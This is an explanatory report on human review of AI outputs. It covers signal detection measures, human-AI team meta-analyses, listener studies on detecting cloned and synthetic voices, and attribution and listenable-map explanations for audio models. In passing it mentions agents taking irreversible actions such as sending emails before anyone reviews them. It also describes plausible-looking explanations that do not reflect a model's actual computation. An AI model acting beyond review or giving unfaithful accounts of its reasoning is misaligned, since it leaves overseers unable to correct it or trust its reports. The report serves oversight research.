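# Human oversight of AI outputs in audio, time series, molecular structures and long agent trajectories

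## What reviewing an AI output involves, and how its quality is measured

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when something is wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and AI developers rely on a form of it whenever they train a model on people's judgments. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity in which particular people are assigned to monitor a system and intervene. They consider it effective if it makes harm rarer or less severe. The least demanding form is handover, where a person takes control when the system fails. Error detection is harder because the person must notice bad outputs and override them. The most demanding form is synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

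Error detection usually takes the form of a review, in which a person, the reviewer, must accept or reject an output. According to Gaube and colleagues, whether this works depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the reviewer can detect them, and whether the available intervention helps. Detectability is much less certain for a recording, a heart trace, a molecule or the log of a long agent run than for a paragraph of text or a photograph.

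### One review from start to finish

Suppose a chatbot has written three sentences about a museum's opening hours. The reviewer can read them directly. She looks for faults by comparing the hours with the museum's website, then accepts the answer or sends it back. This takes perhaps a minute. Checking a generated picture of a hand is even quicker, since she already knows how many fingers to expect.

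A two-minute recording takes two minutes to play, and a reviewer cannot skim it as she would a page. To compare the voice at the start with the voice at the end, she has to rely on memory or play the recording again. If she has to judge whether a voice is real and has never heard the speaker, she can compare it only with her general sense of how people sound, which is often not enough to pick out synthetic speech.

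An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity. A ten-second recording from twelve leads, at 500 samples a second, contains 60,000 numbers. That is too many for a person to read, but they fit on one sheet of paper when plotted. The plot is hard to review because its form is unfamiliar, not because reviewing it takes long. A reviewer needs training to see that an AI system has given it the wrong diagnosis.

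Molecules also need to be drawn for review. A program may write aspirin as `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`, text that a chemist can turn into a structure with some effort but most people cannot. Once software has drawn it, a chemist may spot an impossible bond in seconds. But if a model has proposed a new molecule as a drug, the important and difficult questions are whether a laboratory can make it and whether it will do what the model predicts. A chemist cannot answer either from the drawing, and there is no reference to check against because nobody has made the molecule yet.

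An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening web pages or editing files. Each step of a 500-step run may be easy to read, but at twenty seconds a step, reviewing the whole run takes about two and three-quarter hours. The fault may be a misread date at step 40 that every later step depends on. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people checking a web-browsing agent's work missed small errors with large effects, in a record they described as verbose and repetitive. Rejecting an agent's run is also harder than rejecting a proposed molecule, because the agent may already have taken actions that can't be undone, such as sending emails. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes an argument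 that an overseer needs real power over the system and its effects as well as access to the relevant facts. A reviewer who reads the log the next morning may have those facts but be unable to change what the agent did.

### Renderings, explanations, summaries and checks

Reviewers can use four kinds of help. A rendering changes the form of the material so that a person can perceive it. Examples are a plot of a signal, a structure drawing, and a spectrogram, which is a picture of sound with time running across and pitch running upwards. An explanation is an account of why a model gave its output, often made by marking the parts of the input that influenced it. A summary is a shorter version, in which a person or a program has chosen what to leave out. An automatic check is either a program that tests the output against a rule, or an AI reviewer, which is another model that scores or flags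 the output. Any of these can mislead a reviewer. For example, a badly chosen scale on a plot can make an important wave look flat.

Explanations cause the most confusion because they describe the model, while the reviewer wants to know about the output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's decision process, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. Faithfulness is hard to observe directly, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test in which an observer sees a model's answer, with or without the explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a slightly altered question. If the explanation is faithful, seeing it should make the predictions more accurate.

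A model might label a heart trace abnormal because of electrical hum from one hospital's machines. A faithful explanation might consist of small weights scattered over thousands of samples in the trace, which would be accurate but useless to a cardiologist. The model might instead give the explanation "irregular rhythm, no P waves" (P waves are the small bumps before each beat), which reads like a textbook but has no connection with what the model computed.

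People do seem to be misled by the second sort. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people answers they could not check. Reasoning traces (the step-by-step text a model writes before answering) and explanations written afterwards made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Only arguments both for and against an answer helped them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Reading the reasoning closely may not help much either. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which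 steps in a reasoning text had influenced a later step. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness matters to a reviewer. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to accepting or rejecting a single recommendation, and judge an explanation by whether it lets a person verify the answer. In their example, an AI system reports that there is a way through a maze and highlights a path. The person traces the path, and if it crosses no walls the answer is right, however the system arrived at it. Fok and Weld narrow the disagreement by allowing that faithful explanations may help with debugging a model or predicting how it will generalise.

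Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 pairings of a task with a type of explanation, taken from published experiments. In five pairings the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24 it did not, and the person and the AI together did better in only three, where the AI's answer and confidence score had the same effect without any explanation. However, Fok and Weld sorted the pairings themselves, after the results were published. A later experiment is also hard to reconcile with the pattern. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They scored 48.5% when they saw only its answers and 72.5% when they also saw its explanations. Fok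 and Weld had classed logical reasoning with written rationales as a task where explanations do not allow verification, so either their theory is too strict or their sorting is imprecise. Even with explanations, participants left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a reviewer goes through 100 outputs, 10 of them faulty. The figures are invented.

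| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound outputs | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of outputs that are faulty, is 10%. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags, here 18 of 90, or 20%. Overall, the reviewer judges 80 of the 100 outputs correctly, fewer than the 90 that a person would get right by accepting everything unread.

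Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgments on uncertain evidence, gives a better description. Each output makes some impression of wrongness on the reviewer. Faulty outputs make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags whatever passes a certain level, called the criterion. The distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations, is d′ (d-prime), and it measures how well the reviewer can tell faulty from sound:

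d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the table, d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. The position of the criterion has its own formula, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives in the standard form:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A reviewer who flags readily has a negative c, and one who wants strong evidence before flagging has a positive c. In the table, c is 0.

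An example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) shows why it helps to have two numbers. Two people take a memory test in which half the faces are ones they have seen before and half are new. The first person calls 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones "old", and so gets 84% right. The second calls 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones "old", and gets 74% right. Both have a d′ of about 2, so their memories are equally good, but the second person is readier to say "old". A reviewer who was as ready to call outputs faulty would catch nearly every faulty one but also reject half of the sound ones, which might suit a hospital but would be unacceptable in a call centre.

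How far a flag can be trusted depends on how common faults are. In the table, 8 of the 26 flags are correct, or 31%. If only one output in a hundred were faulty, the same reviewer with the same d′ would see 10 faulty and 990 sound outputs in every thousand, and would flag 8 of the faulty ones and 198 of the sound ones. About 4% of the flags would then be correct. Low base rates have this effect on any reviewer, human or automatic, and the only remedies are a much lower false alarm rate or a second review of the flagged outputs.

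These formulas assume that both groups of impressions follow normal curves of equal spread. A hit rate of 100% has no finite z, so researchers apply a correction, such as counting 10 hits out of 10 as 9.5. With so few faulty cases, d′ depends heavily on the correction. It also depends on the cases being reviewed, not only on the reviewer. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), about 200 people per algorithm checked pairs of faces that face recognition software had matched. Their ability to tell true matches from false ones fell at the looser security settings, and with one algorithm's pairs they also applied a less cautious criterion.

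Often nobody knows which outputs are faulty, and the best available evidence is whether two reviewers agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a second reviewer flags 20 of the 100 outputs, 12 of which the first reviewer also flagged. Both accept 66, so they agree on 78. Given how often each of them flags, they would agree on 64.4% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.644) / 0.356, or 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A high kappa does not show that the reviewers are right, since they may make the same mistakes.

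### How to test a tool

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying signal detection to human oversight, for unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. This requires test cases that the tester already knows to be faulty or sound. Testers usually seed errors by placing known faults in otherwise sound material, then mix in sound cases of the same kind. The seeded faults should resemble those the system really makes. Faults are usually far more common in the test than in daily use, so the share of flags that are correct will usually be higher in the test than at work, and the tester has to recalculate it for the real base rate.

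*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows what a test of reviewers misses if it includes no sound outputs. Its reviewers were five AI models, but the same design would work with people. In 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of the user's requirements or broke exactly one. The experiment kept the evidence the same and varied how detailed an account the assistant gave of its checking. The hit rate barely changed, from 99.3% with no account to 100% with the most detailed one. But in the most susceptible model, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed, so that it rejected almost every recommendation, sound or flawed. The evidence of each error was always visible, so the result does not cover concealed errors.

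Time and confidence should be recorded along with accuracy, because they can change when accuracy doesn't. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display for agent runs, participants found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, with no meaningful gain in accuracy. Measuring only speed and confidence would have made the display look successful.

Finally, the test should compare the person alone, the tool alone and the two together. A rendering such as a spectrogram gives no answer by itself, so the comparison is between the person with it and the person without it. Where a model supplies the answers under review, another baseline is to accept every answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) built its first study around questions that the model answered correctly 75% of the time, so accepting every answer would score 75%. Neither of the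 two simple aids tested gave an overall advantage, though reading arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong. In the second study, people searched the web to check the model's answers and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also revisited an earlier, more hopeful experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people questioned a chatbot before answering. People may have succeeded on its factual questions largely because they gave their own answer when they already knew it and deferred to the chatbot when they did not. This policy is sensible, but it involves no skill at catching the model's errors, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the reviewer knows. Fok and Weld list Bowman and colleagues' experiment as one of the five successes in their table.

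### What people and AI have achieved together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g (the difference between two averages in standard deviations) of 0.64. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to what a reviewer does.

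The average combines opposite results. The pair beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments with both results. The AI scored 73% both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds from images. On the reviews, people scored 55% and the pair 69%. On the birds, people scored 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues guess that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, review is weakest on the tasks where the AI most outperforms the reviewer.

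Those experiments mostly predate today's generative models. In October 2026 the same three researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents find, screen and analyse studies, and repeat the process as new ones appear. It covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier work. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). Humans audited only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, but the agreement with the earlier hand-made analysis is somewhat reassuring.

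The right baseline depends on why the reviewer is there. If the law or the stakes rule out using the AI alone, the relevant figure is the improvement over people working alone. Average accuracy can also understate the value of a reviewer whose purpose is to prevent a rare disaster. Still, when an AI system already outperforms people, the evidence is against expecting a reviewer to reduce errors overall.

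The two analyses differ on explanations. The first found that they made no significant difference. In the second, Vaccaro and colleagues link them to larger gains over people working alone, but the same gains could appear if explanations merely led people to accept more of a better system's answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think feedback is what is missing. They re-analysed the studies behind the 2024 paper and found that participants were told which answers were correct in only 10 of the 74. Where people got explanations but no feedback, the human–AI pair did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but it rests on 24 effect sizes, its interval includes zero, and no study had varied the feedback experimentally. Feedback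 is also scarce in most of the work this report covers. A chemist who approves a proposed molecule may wait months for a laboratory result, and a reviewer who wrongly accepts an agent's run may never learn of the mistake.

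## How well people judge synthetic speech by ear

In most research on how people judge AI-made sound, listeners decide whether a voice belongs to a person or a machine. Experimenters like this question because they know the right answer for every clip. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes the largest such study so far, which was run as an online game.

### The listening game

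In Müller and Choong's game, a player hears a clip of English speech, can replay it as often as they like, and answers "real" or "fake". The game then shows the correct answer and a machine detector's answer. The researchers kept the results of the 1,768 people who played at least five rounds, a total of 35,532 judgments.

Each clip had an even chance of being real or fake. The fakes came from 138 systems that either turn text into speech or convert one speaker's recorded voice into another's. The game chose systems more often if players found their fakes hard to catch. It gave each system a weight of 1 − accuracy/(1 + ε), where accuracy is the share of that system's clips that players had caught so far and ε is a small constant. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021), which describes the first version of the game, used ε = 0.03. At that value, a system that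 players caught half the time would come up about 13 times as often as one they caught 99% of the time. The average score on fakes therefore gives more weight to the ones that are hard to catch.

Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real recordings. Commercial services such as ElevenLabs made the most convincing fakes, and players caught 61.3% of them. (Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, which sells one of these services.) Players caught 65.9% of fakes from systems that generate speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates text. They caught 75.4% of those from sequence-to-sequence systems (an older design), 76.8% of those from flow-matching systems (which gradually shape random noise into speech) and 85.9% of those from ASVspoof 5 (a public competition in detecting synthetic speech).

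Practice helped a little. Players scored 67.0% in their first five rounds and 71.0% once they had played more than fifteen, and scores levelled off at about twenty rounds. Some of the gain may be due to selection, since only 136 people were still playing at round 50 and the less successful may have left sooner. The rest presumably comes from the immediate feedback. Age and native language made little difference, but people who rated themselves experts in computing scored about four points higher than others.

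The machine detector was right 94.5% of the time, though only 83.7% on the chatbot-like systems. Müller and Choong call this stable, citing 95.5% for the detector in the 2021 game. That score seems to come from a detector that relied on silence, which revealed the real recordings among the 2021 clips. After Müller and colleagues trimmed the silence, their detector did about as well as people and struggled with many of the same fakes. The 2026 detector's training included unpublished data, and detectors often do badly on systems they were not trained on, so its lead over people may be smaller on a new voice generator.

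### Have listeners got worse?

Müller and Choong report that players in the 2021 game caught 72.9% of the fakes and recognised 72.7% of the real clips. They compare these figures with those from 2026 and conclude that people are no worse at hearing the artefacts of synthesis but have come to distrust real speech. Measures from signal detection theory can test this conclusion. If a fake counts as a faulty output, the hit rate is the share of fakes called fake, and the false alarm rate is the share of real clips called fake.

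For 2021, the false alarm rate is 100 − 72.7, or 27.3%:

d′ = z(0.729) − z(0.273) = 0.61 + 0.60 = 1.21

For 2026 it is 100 − 64.1, or 35.9%:

d′ = z(0.712) − z(0.359) = 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92

The criterion c moves from about 0 to −0.10, so players became somewhat more willing to answer "fake", but they also became worse at telling real clips from fakes. If they had kept a d′ of 1.21 and had only become more suspicious, rejecting 35.9% of real clips, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes. They caught 71.2%, because their extra suspicion roughly made up for the fakes being harder to detect.

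With a d′ of 0.92 and no bias toward either answer, players would have been right about 67.7% of the time on both real and fake clips. So the 8.6 points they lost on real recordings split roughly into 5 from the lower d′ and 3.6 from their readiness to say "fake". Müller and Choong could still be right in a narrower sense, since modern fakes may contain fewer artefacts. Against the same real recordings, players' d′ was about 0.65 for the commercial fakes and about 1.44 for the ASVspoof 5 fakes.

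Even the fall in d′ is uncertain, because the two games differed in more than the year. The 2026 game took its real recordings from different collections and its fakes from 138 systems instead of 13. Müller and colleagues dropped anyone who played fewer than ten rounds, while the 2026 analysis kept people who played five. The average player judged 32 clips in 2021 and 20 in 2026, so the later group had less practice. The two papers also report different baseline human accuracy for the same 14,912 rounds, 80% in the 2021 paper and 72.8% in the 2026 paper, and the difference is unexplained.

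An experiment from 2024 suggests another reason why people might doubt real voices. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played 40 human recordings to two groups of 50 listeners. One group heard them mixed with generic AI voices, which imitate nobody in particular, and called 81% of the human recordings human. The other group heard them mixed with clones, which copy a particular person's voice, and called only 62% of them human. A third group heard all three kinds together and called 72% of the human recordings human. The groups took part within a week of each other, so a general loss of trust can't explain the difference. Hearing better fakes alongside real speech is enough to make people doubt the real speech, and the 2026 game had better fakes. The game can't show whether people have also become more suspicious outside it.

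### Cloned voices

Clones were the hardest synthetic voices to detect in these experiments. Lavan and colleagues found that listeners separated generic AI voices from human ones with a d′ of 1.30, but for clones d′ was 0.10, which is not reliably different from guessing. They also report a d′ of 2.93 for the third group on the generic voices, but the rates they give imply a value nearer 0.9. The conditions somewhat favoured the clones, because every clip was a single read sentence and the experimenters had removed breaths and other noises from both the human and the synthetic recordings.

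In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs and asked 300 listeners to judge whether clips were real or cloned. The clips included read sentences and answers to open questions, which are closer to natural speech. Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

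| Material | Fakes called fake | Real clips called real | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 game, as given by Müller and Choong | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.21 |
| 2026 game, Müller and Choong | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.92 |
| Clones, Barrington and colleagues | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.73 |
| Generic AI voices, Lavan and colleagues | 59% | 81% | 1.30 |
| Clones, Lavan and colleagues | 42% | 62% | 0.10 |

The d′ values from Lavan and colleagues are averages over individual listeners, while the others come from the overall rates, so small differences between rows mean little. Players of the 2026 game tended to answer "fake", but listeners in the last three rows tended to answer "real", which is another reason not to treat the game as evidence of general distrust.

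Longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 56.7% on read speech, 76.7% on unscripted speech and 83.3% on clips that combined the two. The unscripted clips tended to be longer, so the experiment could not fully separate the effect of length from the effect of being unscripted. The researchers suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open questions.

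A reviewer who knows the speaker, or has a recording of them, may still be fooled by a clone. Barrington and colleagues tested a similar situation by playing two clips to another 304 people and asking whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the typical listener answered "same person" 83% of the time, compared with 11% for two different people with similar voices. A reference recording therefore protects well against an impostor who merely sounds similar, but poorly against a clone. These listeners did not know that any of the voices might be synthetic, and a warning might have made them more careful.

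### Scam calls and edited recordings

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested whether people could tell AI voices from human ones in simulated scam calls. They wrote four call openings, with "um" and "uh" included, and had both AI voices and human speakers deliver each one calmly and urgently. The 22 listeners judged the 16 clips correctly 37.5% of the time, which Bhatti and colleagues describe as worse than chance.

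That description is misleading, because listeners could also answer "unsure" and the analysis counted this as wrong. Someone who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed at random otherwise would score 37.5% on average. The d′ near zero is a better summary and fits the results for clones, but the study used only two human speakers and two AI voices, so the result may reflect those four voices as much as scam calls in general. Listeners took hesitations and filler words as signs of a human and smooth delivery as a sign of a machine, although the script had given the same hesitations to both. The 40.9% of listeners who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes got 9.6 clips wrong on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

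A reviewer may also need to know which part of a recording is fake, for instance when someone has replaced a few words in a genuine interview. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) had 47 listeners mark the suspicious stretches in 20 clips, of which five were real, five were fully synthetic and ten were a mixture. The researchers divided each clip into 0.2-second windows and checked which ones the listeners had marked.

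| | Synthetic windows marked | Real windows marked |
|---|---|---|
| Real clips | – | 3.6% |
| Wholly synthetic clips | 8.3% | – |
| Mixed clips | 29.3% | 11.4% |

Erscoi and Kinnunen call the 8.3% below chance, but a marking task has no 50% chance level. A single flag counted for about 0.4 seconds, so a listener who recognised a ten-second clip as entirely synthetic and flagged it once would get credit for about 4% of it. The listeners' combined marks classed all five wholly synthetic clips as partly synthetic, so they had noticed something. They also rated those clips lower in quality than the real ones.

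The mixed clips are better evidence because listeners have to locate the synthetic speech, and they missed about 70% of it. The rates in the table give a d′ of about 0.7 within mixed clips, against 0.4 for telling wholly synthetic clips from real ones, so hearing real speech in the same clip may help. Labelling a clip as coming from a verified source had no reliable effect on accuracy. Listeners' confidence averaged 71.5%, while their combined verdict was right on 60% of the clips.

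Older summaries reported similar results with much less certainty. *As good as chance*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers on fakes of all kinds, put accuracy on audio at 62%. For audio, its conclusion that people perform at chance rests on eight results and an interval from 38% to 83%, which is too wide for a firm conclusion. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which listeners caught about 73% of fakes in English and Mandarin, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. Those voices came from older systems, so the figure is probably too high for current ones.

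People can do much better when they have more than the sound to judge by. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of someone talking. When only the voice was fake, the 31 hearing participants caught 90.3% of the clips and wrongly rejected 11.2% of authentic ones, a d′ of about 2.5. The videos and voices differed from those in the other studies, so the picture may not explain all of the improvement. But seeing a face lets people check the voice against lip movements, which they can't do on a phone call.

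### Judging a spoken reply

Detecting synthetic speech is only a proxy for reviewing a voice assistant, which the studies above don't measure. The reviewer already knows the voice is synthetic and has to judge whether the answer is correct, whether the tone suits the person asking, and whether the speech is clear. Someone who can't tell a cloned voice from the original may still notice at once that a spoken answer gives the wrong train time, and being good at detecting synthetic speech doesn't guarantee noticing it.

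Only a few studies come closer. Most are checks that benchmark builders ran with a small panel of raters, and they usually report whether the raters agreed with each other, not whether they were right. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly ran the most careful one, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026). They took 100 prompts, each with two chatbot replies, and had about nine people read each reply and about nine others hear it in a synthetic voice. Everyone scored the replies from 1 to 100.

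The intraclass correlation measures agreement as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies themselves, not from differences between raters or from noise. It was 0.31 for one listener and 0.24 for one reader, a difference that could be chance. One person's score for a spoken reply is therefore a poor guide to what others would think of it, and the same is true of written replies. Averaging the scores of three or four raters gave moderate reliability, and averaging those of nine listeners raised the correlation to 0.81.

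Listeners and readers preferred the same reply on only 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than chance would produce. Some of the disagreement is probably noise from near ties. When an AI model scored the two replies almost equally, one person's rating matched the whole panel's choice only about half the time, and listeners and readers agreed more often when the preference was strong. But they disagreed far more often on prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation than on self-contained ones (68% against 35%), a difference that noise alone would not obviously explain. A company that collects ratings on written replies should not assume they also apply when the replies are read aloud.

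Listening also took longer than reading, at 136 seconds per comparison against 79. Both groups favoured the reply that came second. Longer replies scored higher in both forms, but less so in audio, perhaps because listeners cannot see at a glance how long a reply is. Participants were choosing between harmless replies that models had written to be read, and no reply was known to be wrong.

*MSI-Bench* (2026) tests voice assistants in conversations with several speakers. Eleven people judged the content of replies, marking them as passing or failing specific requirements. Pairs of them agreed 79.3% of the time, a kappa of 0.56. They could read the evidence that an AI judge had cited, which may have made their answers more alike, so people working from the recording alone might agree less.

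*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) had people judge tone in a task with known right answers. A speech generator voiced the same words in two emotional tones, and a language model wrote a fitting reply to each. Annotators heard one version and chose between the two replies. On single remarks, the five annotators scored between 62% and 100%, where guessing would give 50%. On longer conversations, in which they had to work out what had frustrated the speaker, five annotators scored between 88% and 92%. Five people are too few to show how common a poor ear for tone is, but a reviewer who scored 62% would let through many replies that misjudge the speaker's mood.

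Untrained raters may also not mind replies that miss the speaker's tone. *ParaS2S* (2025) tested whether speech models respond to a speaker's manner, and found that people often gave high scores to replies when the mismatch in tone was subtle. These scores may accurately reflect what users will tolerate, but such raters are a weak check on tone. *Speech-DRAME* (2025), which collected ratings of acted dialogue, likewise found some of its lowest agreement on questions about emotion.

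Raters' agreement about translated speech depends heavily on the question and the material. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) reports near-perfect agreement on the overall quality of translated podcasts and much less on dubbed video. Raters agreed more on whether a medical translation was safe to use than on its rhythm and intonation. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), three raters chose the better of two spoken translations from English. They were unanimous on 59% of the Japanese pairs and 47% of the Spanish pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.29.

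Raters can agree closely because ambiguous items were removed beforehand. *TELEVAL* (2025), a Chinese benchmark for spoken assistants, reports moderate to almost perfect agreement among its raters, but it had already discarded items on which a majority of five earlier annotators could not agree. Reviewers at work have to judge ambiguous cases too. Raters can also agree because they make the same mistake. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) warns that listeners readily notice loudness, although a louder clip is not better speech, so replies should be set to the same volume before anyone compares them by ear.

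None of these studies planted known factual errors in spoken answers and counted how many the listeners caught. There is therefore no hit rate or false alarm rate for noticing by ear that a voice assistant has said something untrue, which is the most ordinary task in reviewing one.

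## Explaining what an audio model heard

When people can't hear what is wrong with a recording, a model that flags it might help by showing them where to listen. Researchers have built many kinds of explanation for audio models. Most studies measure how faithful the explanations are to the model or ask which ones people prefer. Few test whether the explanations help listeners judge recordings more accurately, which is what matters to a reviewer.

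### From waveform to spectrogram

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure readings. To make a spectrogram, software cuts the list into short overlapping windows and calculates how much energy each window contains at each frequency. Each window becomes one column of a picture, with low frequencies at the bottom and brighter colours for more energy. In *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, Zhang and Lim (2021) used three-second clips of 48,000 readings each. They cut each clip into 0.04-second windows that overlapped by 0.01 seconds, and used 128 frequency bands. This gives a picture of about 100 columns and 12,800 cells.

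A longer window separates close tones better but blurs sounds that are close in time. A window of 0.04 seconds, for example, can separate tones about 25 hertz apart, but two clicks inside it blur into one. The calculation also yields a phase for each cell, which records where the wave is in its cycle. The picture leaves out phase, but software needs it to turn a spectrogram back into sound.

A highlighted patch of a spectrogram is harder to interpret than one in a photograph, which usually covers an object with an edge. Sounds have no outline, and sounds that occur together add up in the same cells of the spectrogram. One patch may contain part of a vowel, a passing car and the hiss of the microphone, and the highlighting doesn't show which of them influenced the model. A single voice also spreads over many frequency bands at once, so a patch rarely contains a whole sound that a listener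 would recognise. Zhang and Lim considered spectrograms too technical for the public and put a coloured bar under the spoken words instead, but one participant still thought the colours showed the rise and fall of the voice.

### Attribution on the spectrogram

Attribution methods score each cell or moment by its influence on the model's answer. The simplest method measures how much the answer would change if that cell or moment changed slightly. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, adds up these changes as the input moves gradually from a neutral baseline to the recording.

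The results make sense when the model detects something with clear limits. Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024) added short bursts of noise to speech and trained a model to detect them, as described in *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*. In their example, the highlighting fell on the burst. With a model trained to detect synthetic voices, the highlighting was scattered over the spectrogram, and nobody could say whether it was in the right place, because a synthetic voice has no single faulty part.

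Different methods can also give opposite accounts of the same model. Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, applied four methods to one fake-speech detector. For one recording, DeepSHAP indicated that the detector relied mainly on the pauses, while GradientSHAP indicated that it relied on the speech. The methods also disagreed across a whole dataset. Part of the reason may be the baseline with which each method compares a recording, which was a set of genuine recordings for DeepSHAP and pure silence for GradientSHAP. A pause hardly differs from silence, so GradientSHAP can assign it little importance.

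Grinberg and colleagues then used recordings that mixed real and fake speech, where the highlighting should fall on the fake parts. GradientSHAP gave more weight to the real parts. The researchers' own method did best on most measures of faithfulness, but only about half of its highest-scoring moments were in the fake parts. They also checked an earlier claim, based on about 100 samples for each type of attack, that the faults that give away fake speech are in vowels. In one dataset the detector relied most on unstressed vowels, then on consonants. In another it relied about equally on all vowels and least on consonants. Analysts should therefore be slow to generalise from a few highlighted clips.

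A faithful map may still be of no use to an expert. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech*, Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024) tested six explanation methods on a model that detected Parkinson's with 81% accuracy. A second classifier that received only the best method's highlights reached 89%, compared with 82% for one that received full spectrograms, so the highlights carried relevant information. But Mancini and colleagues judged that people could not easily interpret the highlights, although they did not test this with clinicians.

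### Listenable maps

A listenable map lets a person hear the part of the recording that influenced the model. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) describes a method in which a second network uses the classifier's internal activity to produce a mask, which keeps some cells of the spectrogram and removes the rest. Software then combines the remaining cells with the phase of the original recording to turn them back into sound.

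The second network learns by making this quantity as small as possible:

loss = a · L(M × X) − b · L((1 − M) × X) + c · |M|

X is the spectrogram and M is the mask, which is 1 for cells to keep and 0 for cells to remove. L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to its original answer, so it is small when the classifier is still confident in that answer. The first term rewards keeping the cells the classifier needs, and the second rewards leaving nothing useful among the removed cells. The third penalises large masks, since keeping the whole recording would otherwise satisfy the first two. The weights a, b and c balance the three terms.

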